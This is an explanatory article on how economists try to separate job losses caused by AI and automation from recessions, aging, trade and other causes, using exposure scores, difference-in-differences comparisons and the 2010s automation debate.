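# Telling job losses caused by AI apart from recessions, aging and other causes in economic data

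## Why one indicator can have many causes

Automation means that machines or software take over tasks that employers used to pay people to do. Economists call this displacement and have long tried to measure its effect on jobs and pay. This is hard because official statistics measure jobs, wages and output but include almost no information about why they changed. A recession, a rise in retirements or an increase in cheap imports can affect the data in the same way as a new machine.

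The question has become more pressing since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot is built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text and can write prose and computer code. Hiring of young Americans has since fallen in some of the jobs that such systems do well, and economists disagree about how much of the fall AI explains. They had a similar argument in the 2010s about robots and factory work. If AI ever changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, the first signs will probably appear in the same few statistics.

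### What the main indicators measure

In the United States, most of the figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Every month the Census Bureau surveys a sample of about 60,000 households for BLS, according to an archived edition of BLS's *How the Government Measures Unemployment*. People count as unemployed only if they had no job in the survey week, were available for work and had made specific efforts to find it in the previous four weeks, according to the Illinois Department of Employment Security's *Glossary of Labor Force Terms Used in the Current Population Survey*. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The employment rate is the share of the population that has a job.

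The unemployment rate can fall while the employment rate stays the same. If 600 of 1,000 adults work and 30 are looking for work, the unemployment rate is 30 out of 630, or 4.8%. If ten of those 30 stop looking, it drops to 20 out of 620, or 3.2%, but the employment rate stays at 60% because the number of people working hasn't changed. The employment rate does fall when people retire, so economists often prefer the rate for prime-age adults, those aged 25 to 54.

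A separate BLS survey of employers counts jobs on payrolls. In November 2026 the two surveys seemed to disagree. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet unemployment fell because the labor force lost about 178,000 people. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that hardly anyone was left to hire. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) took the same figures as a hint that employers were pulling back because of high interest rates and inflation. Rainey also credits heavy investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

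Employment changes through two flows, hires and separations (people who quit, retire or lose their jobs). BLS collects both from employers. A company that stops replacing people who leave will shrink without laying anyone off, so layoff counts alone can miss a decline. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found this pattern of few layoffs but less hiring in interviews at 58 companies that use the AI model Claude. The companies were customers of Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the interviews show how a decline can happen but not how common it is.

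Average hourly pay rose 3% in the year to November 2026 while prices rose about 3.7%, so its buying power fell. But average pay also changes when the mix of workers changes. If a firm dismisses its lowest-paid staff, its average wage rises even if nobody gets a raise.

Two more indicators concern output. Productivity is output per hour of work, which BLS calculates. The labor share is the part of national or business income that goes to workers, and both BLS and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency behind the figures for gross domestic product, publish data for it. A little algebra ties the two together:

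$$\text{labor share} = \frac{\text{hourly pay} \times \text{hours}}{\text{price} \times \text{output}} = \frac{\text{hourly pay} / \text{price}}{\text{output} / \text{hours}}$$

The top of the last fraction is pay adjusted for prices and the bottom is productivity, so the labor share falls whenever productivity grows faster than real pay. Robots could cause this, and so could a company with few competitors that raises its prices and keeps wages the same.

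### From tasks to jobs

Software rarely takes over a whole job at once. *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work* (Chanoi, 2026) gives the example of a receptionist. Grammar software can do the proofreading and voice-to-text software can speed up the transcribing, but neither greets visitors. Whether the occupation then employs fewer people depends largely on how customers respond.

Suppose a translation agency needs five hours of a translator's time for each document and customers order 1,000 documents a month, for a total of 5,000 hours. New software writes the first draft and cuts the time per document to two and a half hours, and the agency, under pressure from rivals, halves its price. The software takes over the same tasks however many orders follow, but the agency needs 3,750 hours, a quarter less than before, if orders rise to 1,500, and 6,000 hours, a fifth more than before,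 if they rise to 2,400.

Total hours here stay the same if orders double. In general, whether they rise or fall depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the price is proportional to the labor time per unit, *h*, and the elasticity is a constant ε, total hours are proportional to *h* to the power (1 − ε). A fall in *h* then raises total hours when ε is above 1 and lowers them when it is below 1.

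An occupation can shrink without total employment falling. Translators may find other work, and customers who pay less for translations can spend the savings on something else. The Stanford economist Chandar (2025) points out in *AI and Labor Markets* that earlier technologies reduced the demand for labor in some occupations while raising it in others and creating new kinds of work, and that employment stayed fairly stable for decades. Early surveys on AI are consistent with this. Chanoi describes research by Kathryn Bonney of the Census Bureau and colleagues, in which a significant share of firms using AI said it replaced tasks their workers had done, but very few reported any change in headcount. However, Chandar leaves open the possibility that AI will become good enough to do the new kinds of work as well.

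### The exposure comparison

Saying that AI reduced a country's employment by 100,000 jobs means that employment is 100,000 lower than it would have been without AI. Nobody can observe what employment would have been without AI, so a study needs a stand-in for it. Economists call the reasoning that justifies attributing a change to one cause rather than another identification.

Sometimes almost any indicator is enough to identify a cause. Unemployment jumped so sharply in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic that few other explanations were plausible, as Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic note in *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026). They think AI's effects may be more like those of the internet or trade with China, which came slowly and mixed with the effects of other changes.

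Employers' own explanations for layoffs may be unreliable. According to a review by Brookings, a Washington research institution, a chief executive can take more pride in blaming AI for layoffs than in admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic.

So researchers mostly use other workers as the stand-in. They give each occupation a score for AI exposure, meaning how far AI could do its tasks or how far people already use AI for them. Then they compare more and less exposed occupations before and after some date, often the release of ChatGPT. With *E* for employment in the more exposed occupations and *O* for employment in the others, the calculation is

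$$\text{estimated effect} = (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (O_{\text{after}} - O_{\text{before}})$$

Economists call the comparison between a group exposed to AI and another group over time a difference-in-differences. In an invented example, employment starts at 100 in both groups and falls over two years to 95 in the exposed group and 99 in the other. The estimate is (95 − 100) − (99 − 100), or −4. Economists use the other group's one-point loss as a guess at what would have happened to the exposed group without AI, and attribute the remaining four points to AI.

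Real gaps can be much smaller. *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The formula gives −0.08 points, meaning that unemployment rose very slightly less for the most exposed workers.

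Everything hangs on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel if AI had never arrived. Suppose the change in the exposed group is the sum of a shock *c* that hits everybody equally, an extra shock *s* that has nothing to do with AI, and an effect *a* of AI itself, and break down the other group's change in the same way. Subtraction removes *c* and leaves

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_E - a_O) + (s_E - s_O)$$

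The first bracket is about AI and the second is an error. In another version of the invented example, AI has no effect, but interest rates rise. The rise happens to hurt software companies and banks, which employ many people in exposed occupations. Employment falls five points in the exposed group and one point in the other. The estimate is again −4, and the employment figures are the same as before.

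The opposite error is also possible. Massenkoff and McCrory found that during the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among workers less exposed to AI, because more of them had in-person jobs. Comparing 2019 with 2020 would have made AI exposure appear to protect workers from unemployment.

One check is to look at earlier years. If the exposed occupations were already losing two points a year relative to the rest, a gap of four points after two years just continues the old trend. Economists call such an earlier trend a pre-trend, and they test for it by applying the same formula to years before the technology existed, when the result should be close to zero. This test detects slow-moving causes, but it doesn't detect a shock that arrives in the same months as the AI.

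Researchers can also try to rule out other causes. Chandar describes how his team checked whether the pattern remained after they excluded the tech sector, computer jobs and jobs that people can do from home. They also compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm, so that a bad year for the whole firm would cancel out. Chandar acknowledges that this removes the effect of interest rates only if higher rates reduce a firm's hiring similarly across all kinds of jobs. If the firm cuts mainly programmers and analysts, the effect of higher rates is still counted as an effect of AI.

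### Rival causes

A confounder is another cause that moves the indicator at the same time as automation does, or in the same places or occupations. These are the usual suspects in disputes about jobs:

- Aging lowers the employment rate as people retire, even if no employer has cut a single position.
- Recessions and high interest rates make firms freeze hiring, which hurts newcomers first, much as software that does junior work would.
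- Imports can close the same kind of factory, in the same kind of town, that would otherwise have bought robots.
- Market power lets a company raise prices or hold down pay, so labor's share of income falls with no new machine in the building.
- Lower immigration slows the growth of the workforce and so of employment, and in a monthly jobs report that is hard to tell from employers needing fewer people.
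- Remote work changes the same computer-based jobs that language models can do. A firm may send them abroad, or prefer experienced staff because beginners learn less at a distance.
- Education keeps young people out of work while they study, and disrupted schooling can make a class of graduates harder to place, so youth employment falls as it would if AI did entry-level tasks.

Brookings and SIEPR both add another cause, the surge in hiring during the pandemic years. Companies that hired too many people in 2021 would likely have cut some of those jobs later even without ChatGPT.

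How much each of these causes matters depends on the method. Aging badly distorts a country's overall employment rate but has little effect on a comparison between 24-year-olds in two sets of occupations. Remote work is a minor problem for national totals, but it can seriously distort a comparison of occupations with high and low AI exposure, because so many of the jobs that people can do from home also get high exposure scores.

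### How researchers score AI exposure

The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study led from OpenAI. It uses O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that breaks about 1,000 occupations down into some 19,000 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether access to an LLM could cut the time for each task by at least half with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the LLM alone could do that, 0.5 if it would take extra software built on top, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the weighted average of its task scores, with core tasks counting double. For example, an occupation with five equally weighted tasks, one rated 1, two 0.5 and two 0, would score 0.4.

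On this scale, about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. Eloundou and colleagues noted that the score does not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one. They did not predict when firms would adopt the technology, and they doubted whether a list of tasks captures everything a competent worker does.

The estimated number of exposed workers depends heavily on the half point given to tasks that need extra software. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers have more than half their tasks exposed if such tasks count for nothing, but up to 49% have half or more exposed if other tools and software count in full. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven newer models re-rate the tasks and adjusted the results to actual use of AI. Their index shows fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores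 with the half point, but more without it. They argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it reflects how much credit to give software that does not yet exist.

Exposure scores also depend on the rater. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 rules and produced a 3.6-fold spread in average exposure. The models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work.

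Other scores start from how people use AI. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched more than four million conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks, which began Anthropic's Economic Index. They classed 57% of the use as augmentation, where AI helps a person do or learn something, and 43% as automation, where the person hands the task over. Massenkoff and McCrory later combined such records with the 2023 ratings into a score they call observed exposure. A task counts only if it is feasible according to the 2023 ratings and has enough work-related use in Claude's records, and automated use is weighted twice as heavily as augmentation. They estimate that LLMs could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but that Claude covered 33%.

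A usage score of zero for a legal task may mean that AI cannot do it, or that lawyers do it with a specialized product whose use Anthropic cannot observe. Mouchel and colleagues also point out that a task rated 0 in 2023 cannot score above zero on observed exposure, however much people use Claude for it, so the newer measure is not an independent test of the older one. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of about 9,700 Claude users, the share of their work that respondents said AI could do was higher than observed exposure but lower than theoretical exposure. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

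These instruments give different readings for the same occupation. Chanoi lists several scores for computer programmers, including one that Michael Webb built from the wording of patents and one by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans that matches AI's capabilities to human abilities.

| Score | What the number means | Computer programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Webb | Rank among occupations, out of 100 | 94 |
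| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Overlap between AI and the abilities the job needs, on a relative scale | 1.272 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Share of tasks an LLM could do in half the time | 0.9 |
| Handa and colleagues | Share of all Claude conversations that concern the job's tasks | 6.1% |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Share of the job's tasks that Claude already covers | 75% |

All five scores put programmers near the top, and some of them agree well across occupations. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between an LLM score and the one by Felten and colleagues (1 would be perfect agreement). But Lund and colleagues cite research by Morgan Frank and others in which a decade's worth of scores correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, probably because the older ones rated other technologies. Chandar thinks the scores are better than their reputation, because the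 2023 ratings line up closely with later use of Microsoft's Copilot. He also notes that they predict changes in employment, but this is weaker evidence, since a score that happened to pick out jobs sensitive to interest rates would predict such changes too.

A high score doesn't mean that workers are close to being displaced. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but they are cheap enough to compete with people on just 0.3% of job tasks.

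### Why the comparison gives no national total

Suppose now that a researcher has dealt with every confounder, so that the error term is zero. What remains is the effect on exposed occupations minus the effect on the others, and many different situations produce the same difference. In the invented example, with two groups of equal size, all of these yield an estimate of −4:

| What AI does | Exposed group | Other group | Average of both |
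|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys exposed jobs and leaves the rest alone | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Destroys exposed jobs, and the people who lost them spend less everywhere | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Pushes workers out of exposed jobs into other ones | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Makes the economy richer, and only the other group grows | 0 | +4 | +2 |

Total employment falls by 4% in one of these cases and rises by 2% in another. Massenkoff and McCrory accept this limit in their own study and would not attribute a rise in unemployment to AI if it happened in parallel for all workers.

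To turn the relative effect into a national figure, a researcher has to assume how AI affected the less exposed occupations. The simplest assumption is that it didn't affect them, which was easier to defend when few firms used AI. Anthropic estimates that either robots or language models can now do tasks that make up about 80% of working time, which leaves few workers to serve as a comparison group unaffected by AI.

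## The fall in the US employment rate and the automation alarm of the 2010s

The Great Recession ended in June 2009, but the US labor market took most of the next decade to recover. Unemployment peaked at 10% in October 2009. The participation rate, the share of adults in the labor force, fell from about 66% before the recession to below 63% by 2015, so part of the later drop in unemployment came from people who had stopped looking for work. Job growth had been poor even before the recession. The 2000s were the first decade since the Great Depression with no net job growth, as the Stanford Social Innovation Review noted in its review of *Race Against the Machine*, the book that brought computers into the discussion of weak job growth.

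### What the alarm claimed

*Race Against The Machine* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2012) is a summary of the two MIT researchers' 2011 ebook. They noted that by 2010 investment in equipment and software was back to 95% of its historical peak and layoffs had returned to their usual level, but hiring had not picked up. They considered three possible explanations: the economy was growing too slowly after a bad recession; the country was running short of the big ideas that raise living standards, as the economist Tyler Cowen argued; or technology was ending the need for work, as the writer Jeremy Rifkin had predicted in 1995.

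In *Race Against the Machine*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee accepted that demand was weak but thought this was "not the whole story". They argued that incomes had stagnated because innovation had become so fast that it left many people behind, which they called a Great Restructuring. They didn't say what share of unemployment it caused, and they expected some human skills to become more valuable. Their evidence from the recovery was that companies were buying machines without hiring people, but this timing doesn't show that the machines were replacing workers. A company might also replace its worn-out trucks before it risks hiring new drivers.

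The figure behind the alarm came from two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne (2013), who wrote in *The Future of Employment* that "about 47 percent of total US employment is at risk". They and a group of machine-learning experts read the task descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each occupation as automatable or not. They then trained an algorithm to predict these labels from nine O\*NET scores for things they thought computers were bad at, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. They used the algorithm to estimate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations in the data. They classed occupations with a probability of at least 0.7 as high-risk, and these occupations made up 47% of American jobs in 2010.

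They described these jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two" and wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." The figure leaves out wages, the price of machines, regulation and new kinds of work, so it isn't a forecast of unemployment, and it wouldn't be one even if every high-risk occupation disappeared. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) compare it to an estimate someone might have made in 1900, when over 40% of the workforce was in agriculture. Less than 2% is now, and the rest found other jobs.

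In the same article they insisted that their study "wasn't even a prediction." This is only partly fair to their readers, because in 2013 they had also suggested using the probabilities as "a rough timeline" and described high-risk occupations as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

The 47% depends heavily on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, got 64% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31% with one of 0.9. They also doubted some of the experts' original ratings. The experts had rated accountants as fully automatable, for example, although the O\*NET job description includes giving advice. Researchers at the University of Mannheim used surveys of individual workers instead of occupation averages and estimated 9% for the US. Researchers at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, also used worker surveys and estimated 14% across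 OECD countries. Osborne and Frey replied that the Mannheim model used workers' sex, education and income as inputs, so an accountant's job looked safer the more the accountant earned.

### Taking out aging

Meanwhile the population was getting older. In 2008 the first baby boomers reached 62, the earliest age for Social Security retirement benefits, so the employment rate would have fallen somewhat even without new technology.

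To remove the effect of aging, economists ask what the employment rate would be if the mix of ages had stayed the same. The overall rate *E* is an average of each age group's rate *e*, weighted by the group's share *s* of the population:

$$E = \sum_i s_i \, e_i$$

Abraham and Kearney (2020) review the years from 1999 to 2018 in *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio* and give the necessary figures for people aged 16 and over.

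| Age | Share of population, 1999 | Share of population, 2018 | Employment rate, 1999 | Employment rate, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 16.4% | 14.7% | 59.0% | 50.5% |
| 25–34 | 18.3% | 17.3% | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| 35–44 | 21.5% | 15.7% | 82.3% | 80.4% |
| 45–54 | 17.1% | 16.0% | 80.5% | 78.5% |
| 55–64 | 11.1% | 16.3% | 57.7% | 63.1% |
| 65 and over | 15.6% | 19.9% | 11.9% | 18.9% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 64.3% | 60.4% |

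Now keep the population shares of 1999 and put in the employment rates of 2018. Each group's share times its rate gives its contribution in percentage points, from the youngest group to the oldest:

$$8.3 + 14.5 + 17.3 + 13.4 + 7.0 + 2.9 = 63.4$$

If the age mix of adults had stayed as it was in 1999, 63.4% of them would have had a job in 2018. The employment rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point instead of almost four, so aging accounts for about three points of the decline.

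But reversing the calculation, by applying the 2018 population shares to the 1999 employment rates, gives 60.3%. Aging now seems to account for four points, slightly more than the whole decline. The two answers differ because people over 55 became both more numerous and more likely to work, and each method attributes this overlap to a different cause. Abraham and Kearney list the overlap separately. Using finer age groups, split by sex, they find that the changing population lowered the employment rate by 3.8 points and lower employment among people under 55 lowered it by another 2.7. Higher employment among older people added 1.6 points, and the overlap added 1.0.

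Aging alone would have lowered the employment rate by 3.8 points, which equals the net decline, but Abraham and Kearney warn against stopping at that explanation. The 2.7 points lost among younger adults still need explaining, even though higher employment among older people offset them in the total. A good part of that loss was among students, whose falling employment is hard to attribute to automation. Among 16- to 24-year-olds in school, the employment rate fell from 44.3% to 32.9%, while for others of that age it fell from 72.6% to 70.5%. Among prime-age adults, high school graduates and people with some college accounted for most of the decline.

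The estimates also depend on whether education is held fixed and on the final year of the comparison. Americans were becoming better educated as well as older, and educated people are more likely to work. When Abraham and Kearney hold the mix of education fixed too, changes in the population explain 2.6 points instead of 3.8, and the loss among people under 55 grows to 3.2 points. In slides for an earlier version, Abraham and Kearney (2018) stopped at 2016, when the fall was 4.5 points. Two more years of recovery reduced the fall by 0.7 points.

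### Abraham and Kearney's list of causes

Wages are one clue to why employment fell among younger adults. Pay should fall along with employment if employers want fewer workers, but rise if fewer people want to work, because employers then have to compete for them. Abraham and Kearney cite research by Robert Moffitt, who found that falling wages could explain much of the drop in employment between 1999 and 2007 among men and among women other than unmarried mothers. This suggests that employers wanted fewer workers, but it doesn't show whether they had turned to machines or to foreign suppliers.

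For each possible cause, Abraham and Kearney then looked for a credible estimate of how strongly it affects employment and multiplied that estimate by how much the cause had changed since 1999.

| Cause | Estimated reduction in the employment rate, 1999–2018 (points) |
|---|---|
| Import competition from China | 0.92 |
| Industrial robots | 0.43 |
| Disability benefits | 0.17 |
| More people with prison records | 0.12 |
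| Higher minimum wages | 0.10 |
| Food assistance, public health insurance, tax credits for low earners, lack of family leave, immigration | About 0 |
| Child care problems, video games and other leisure, social norms, opioids, occupational licensing, mismatch between workers and jobs | Unclear |

Abraham and Kearney's estimate of the effect of prison records on employment starts from a study in Harris County, Texas, where courts assign defendants at random to courtrooms, some harsher than others. Comparing courtrooms therefore separates the effect of prison from differences between the people who are sent there. Among people who had earned a decent living before, at least two years in prison lowered the chance of having a job two years after release by 39 percentage points. Abraham and Kearney combined this with smaller effects for other groups and an estimate of the number of former prisoners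 nationally. They assumed that 60% of those former prisoners had served time because of harsher policies and arrived at about 307,000 missing workers, which they treat as a rough estimate.

The five quantified causes add up to 1.74 points, slightly less than two-thirds of the 2.7 points lost among people under 55. Abraham and Kearney stress that the causes aren't separable. For example, without disability benefits, fewer of the workers who lost their jobs to imports would have left the labor force, so the estimates may count some people twice. A commentary from Equitable Growth, a Washington research group, questioned whether disability benefits are a cause at all, since people may claim them because the jobs have gone.

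The table has no line for computers, the main subject of the alarm, and its robot figure covers only programmable industrial machines. For computers, Abraham and Kearney rely on David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, who compared local labor markets from 1980 to 2007. Places with many routine jobs (those that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping or assembly work) lost routine jobs but gained others, and their overall employment rates did not change relative to other places. Women's employment rate, however, fell by 1.8 percentage points per decade in a place with many routine jobs (the 75th percentile) relative to one with few (the 25th).

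### Recession or restructuring

Abraham and Kearney could compare two good years, 1999 and 2018, but policymakers in 2010 had to judge during a slump whether unemployment was cyclical or structural. If it was cyclical, more spending would bring the jobs back; if it was structural, the unemployed had the wrong skills or lived in the wrong places. Low interest rates help mainly with cyclical unemployment. Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, argued in 2010 that much of the unemployment came from a mismatch between workers and jobs, which the central bank could do little about.

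A simple index of mismatch takes each field's share of the unemployed and its share of vacancies, and adds up half the differences:

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \left| \frac{u_i}{U} - \frac{v_i}{V} \right|$$

If 60% of the unemployed are builders and 40% are nurses, but 20% of vacancies are for builders and 80% are for nurses, *M* is 0.4, so 40% of the unemployed would have to change fields for the shares to match. At a Federal Reserve conference in 2012, Edward Lazear and James Spletzer reported that mismatch had risen in the recession and then fallen, and concluded that the high unemployment was cyclical. Ayşegül Şahin, Joseph Song, Giorgio Topa and Giovanni Violante (2014) compared where the unemployed were looking for work with where a planner would have sent them. They attributed at most a third of the rise in unemployment to mismatch across industries and occupations, and almost none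 to mismatch between places.

Both results are evidence against the idea that millions of builders and clerks were out of work while jobs for programmers went unfilled. They are weaker evidence against automation in general as a cause of the fall in employment, because if software does away with a task and nobody advertises a new job in its place, total vacancies fall but *M* need not change.

Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu (2012) thought recessions and technology could both be responsible. They found that nearly all losses of routine jobs since the 1980s had happened during or close to recessions, and that these jobs, unlike those lost in earlier recessions, didn't return afterwards. They thought this explained why the recoveries after 1991, 2001 and 2009 brought back so few jobs. Frey and Osborne cited this work as evidence that the loss of routine jobs had caused the low employment of the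 time.

If Jaimovich and Siu are right, researchers can't calculate the effect of automation by subtracting the effect of the recession. Imagine an office with ten clerks and new software that could do the work of four. The boss avoids layoffs while business is good but lets four clerks go in a recession, and the software does their work when business recovers. The four would have kept their jobs for at least some years without the recession, and the boss would have hired four people again without the software. Each cause therefore accounts for all four lost jobs, so subtracting the recession's effect would leave no losses to attribute to automation. Removing recession years from the data creates a similar problem, because it also removes the job losses from automation.

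Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2017) tested the theory abroad, because other rich countries use the same technology. In 71 recessions across 17 countries outside the US, they found that employment did not recover more slowly after the recent ones, even in industries with many routine tasks or robots. This makes technology alone an unlikely explanation, though American firms may still use recessions differently, perhaps because they can dismiss workers more easily.

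Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn (2018) looked for the change in job advertisements, using almost all US online ads from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. They compared cities that the recession had hit hard with cities it had affected little. Employers in the harder-hit cities became more likely to ask for education, experience, and computer and cognitive skills. The difference remained in 2015, when those local labor markets had largely recovered. Firms that raised their requirements more also invested more, as one would expect if they were replacing routine workers with machines and better-trained staff.

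Part of the increase in job requirements has a simpler explanation. Alicia Sasser Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance found that employers ask for more when they have many applicants, and that they relaxed their requirements again as unemployment fell after 2010. Job ads also state what employers would like, and the people they hire may be less qualified. The persistence of the higher requirements and the investment in new machines favor Hershbein and Kahn's explanation, but their comparison can't show how many jobs those machines replaced.

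A severe recession can also lower employment for years without automation. Danny Yagan, whose work Abraham and Kearney discuss, found that in areas where unemployment rose one percentage point more in 2007–2009, the employment rate was still 0.3 percentage points lower in 2015. The recession could have caused this lasting loss, or whatever first hurt those areas could have continued. Abraham and Kearney left lasting recession effects out of their table for lack of evidence on how much they mattered.

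### The productivity argument

Skeptics of the alarm had an argument that needed no comparison of cities or occupations. Since productivity is output per hour, growth rates obey a simple rule, at least approximately:

$$\text{output growth} = \text{productivity growth} + \text{growth in hours worked}$$

If machines put large numbers of people out of work while the economy keeps producing, hours worked fall and productivity, or output per hour, has to grow fast. If 47% of working hours disappeared over 20 years and nobody found other work, hours would fall by about 3.2% a year. Productivity would have to grow at about the same rate just to keep output level, and by more than 5% a year if output grew by 2%.

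US productivity growth slowed in the 2010s, whereas widespread automation should have sped it up. Productivity had grown by almost 3% a year in the decade after 1995. It jumped in 2009 and 2010, as employers cut staff faster than output, and then grew by little more than 1% a year for the rest of the 2010s. Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a labor-oriented think tank, used the slowdown to argue that robots could not be the main problem for American workers. The slowdown is especially awkward for Brynjolfsson and McAfee, whose case depended on technology speeding up. In McKinsey's *Charting technology's new directions*, Brynjolfsson described a "decoupling" in which productivity kept rising while jobs and incomes lagged behind, but productivity growth soon weakened too.

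The argument can rule out catastrophic job losses but is poor at detecting smaller ones. Abraham and Kearney estimate that robots lowered the employment rate by 0.43 percentage points over 19 years, or about 0.7% of all jobs. That would have added roughly 0.04 percentage points to annual productivity growth, too little to see in the data.

Automation's effect on productivity also depends on what displaced workers do next. Say ten factory workers make 100 units each, and then robots allow five of them to make all 1,000. If the other five stay unemployed, output per worker doubles to 200. If they become couriers and each produce the equivalent of 20 units, total output is 1,100 and output per worker rises by only 10%, even though the robots took over the same tasks. Slow productivity growth is therefore strong evidence against mass joblessness from automation but weak evidence against displacement.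 Other forces, such as low investment after a financial crisis, can hold productivity down at the same time, and the official figures may miss some improvements in quality.

### How the forecasts fared

The prime-age employment rate was close to 82% in early 2000 and about 80% in 2007. It dropped to about 75% after the crash. By early 2020 it was back above 80%, and unemployment was 3.5%. The pandemic then caused a much deeper fall, but the rate recovered within three years and in 2023 reached almost 81%, its highest level since 2001.

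This is roughly what the cyclical explanation predicted. If computers had made the skills of millions of people worthless, stronger demand for workers could hardly have brought so many of them back. Still, the recovery took about ten years and didn't reach the level of 2000. In a 2021 note on Abraham and Kearney's review, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also attributed the decline largely to long-term causes and said recessions had made it worse. The recovery also doesn't show what kinds of jobs people went back to.

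*Oops*, an article published by the technology-policy think tank ITIF nine years after Frey and Osborne's paper, mocked the paper's 47% figure. It noted that the US had added 16 million jobs since 2013. Employment had grown by 16.4% among insurance underwriters, who were near the top of the risk ranking, and had fallen by 8.9% among recreational therapists, who were at the bottom. But ITIF treated the 47% as a forecast of job losses, which Frey and Osborne had said it was not.

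Coelli and Borland used a fairer test, which was whether occupations with higher risk scores grew more slowly than others. Between 2013 and 2018, employment grew by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations and 10.9% in other occupations. An increase in the score from a probability of zero to one was associated with 6.6 percentage points less growth, but the scores explained only about 2% of the differences in growth between occupations. Employment of personal care aides, a high-risk occupation, nearly doubled to more than two million.

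Then they added the older distinction between routine and non-routine jobs. Routine office and sales jobs had grown by about 1%, and the other broad groups by 11% or 12%. After accounting for this distinction, the remaining effect of the risk scores was too small to distinguish from zero. Frey and Osborne's ranking therefore predicted the right direction, but only because it partly reflected what economists had known about computers and routine work for a decade.

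In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) later compared the scores with changes in employment in 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, while low-risk occupations did better. But these averages count each occupation equally, whatever its size. Among the high-risk occupations, employment fell by 51% for telemarketers and 47% for switchboard operators, but rose by 131% for fashion models. Without fashion models, the high-risk average would also be a fall of about 6%. The selection of occupations was also unusual, because Broady and colleagues took them from lists of the jobs where Microsoft's Copilot is most and least useful.

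Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations by automation risk may yet prove more accurate than some newer ones. It put most office support work at high risk and most management at low risk, whereas the AI exposure scores that many researchers now use rate professional work as at least as exposed as clerical work. According to Levanon, a labor economist, official occupational data for 2025 show clerical and sales jobs falling sharply while much professional and managerial work grew faster than before.

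### Automation and wage inequality

Employment can recover while wages don't if displaced workers have to accept worse jobs. The strongest argument that the alarm was partly right is therefore about wages.

Economists long explained wage inequality as a race between technology and education. New technology makes graduates more useful, and if universities don't produce enough of them, their pay rises faster than other workers' pay. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, point out that this model doesn't imply a fall in the real wages of less-skilled workers. But after inflation, US men without a high school diploma earned less per hour in the 2010s than in 1980.

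Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2022) argue that when a machine takes over a task, the people who used to do it must compete for the remaining tasks, and their pay can fall outright. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and place of birth, and estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over since 1980. The estimate is high for groups whose members did routine jobs in industries that later automated quickly. Two groups with the same education can therefore have very different estimates, depending on whether they worked mostly in car factories or in hospitals, which helps separate automation from a general shift in favor of graduates.

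Groups with high scores fell behind. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute between 50% and 70% of the change in relative wages from 1980 to 2016 to this displacement. They answer the productivity argument by saying that many machines are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace. A self-checkout till may replace a cashier but save the store very little, so customers don't get much richer and their extra spending creates few new jobs.

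Their percentage applies to the wages of one group relative to another. It doesn't cover inequality within groups, such as the rise of the top 1%. They need a model of the whole economy to estimate how much any group lost in dollars. They measure automation partly by the fall in labor's share of an industry's income, which can have other causes, but they get similar results when they use only the part of the fall associated with robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery.

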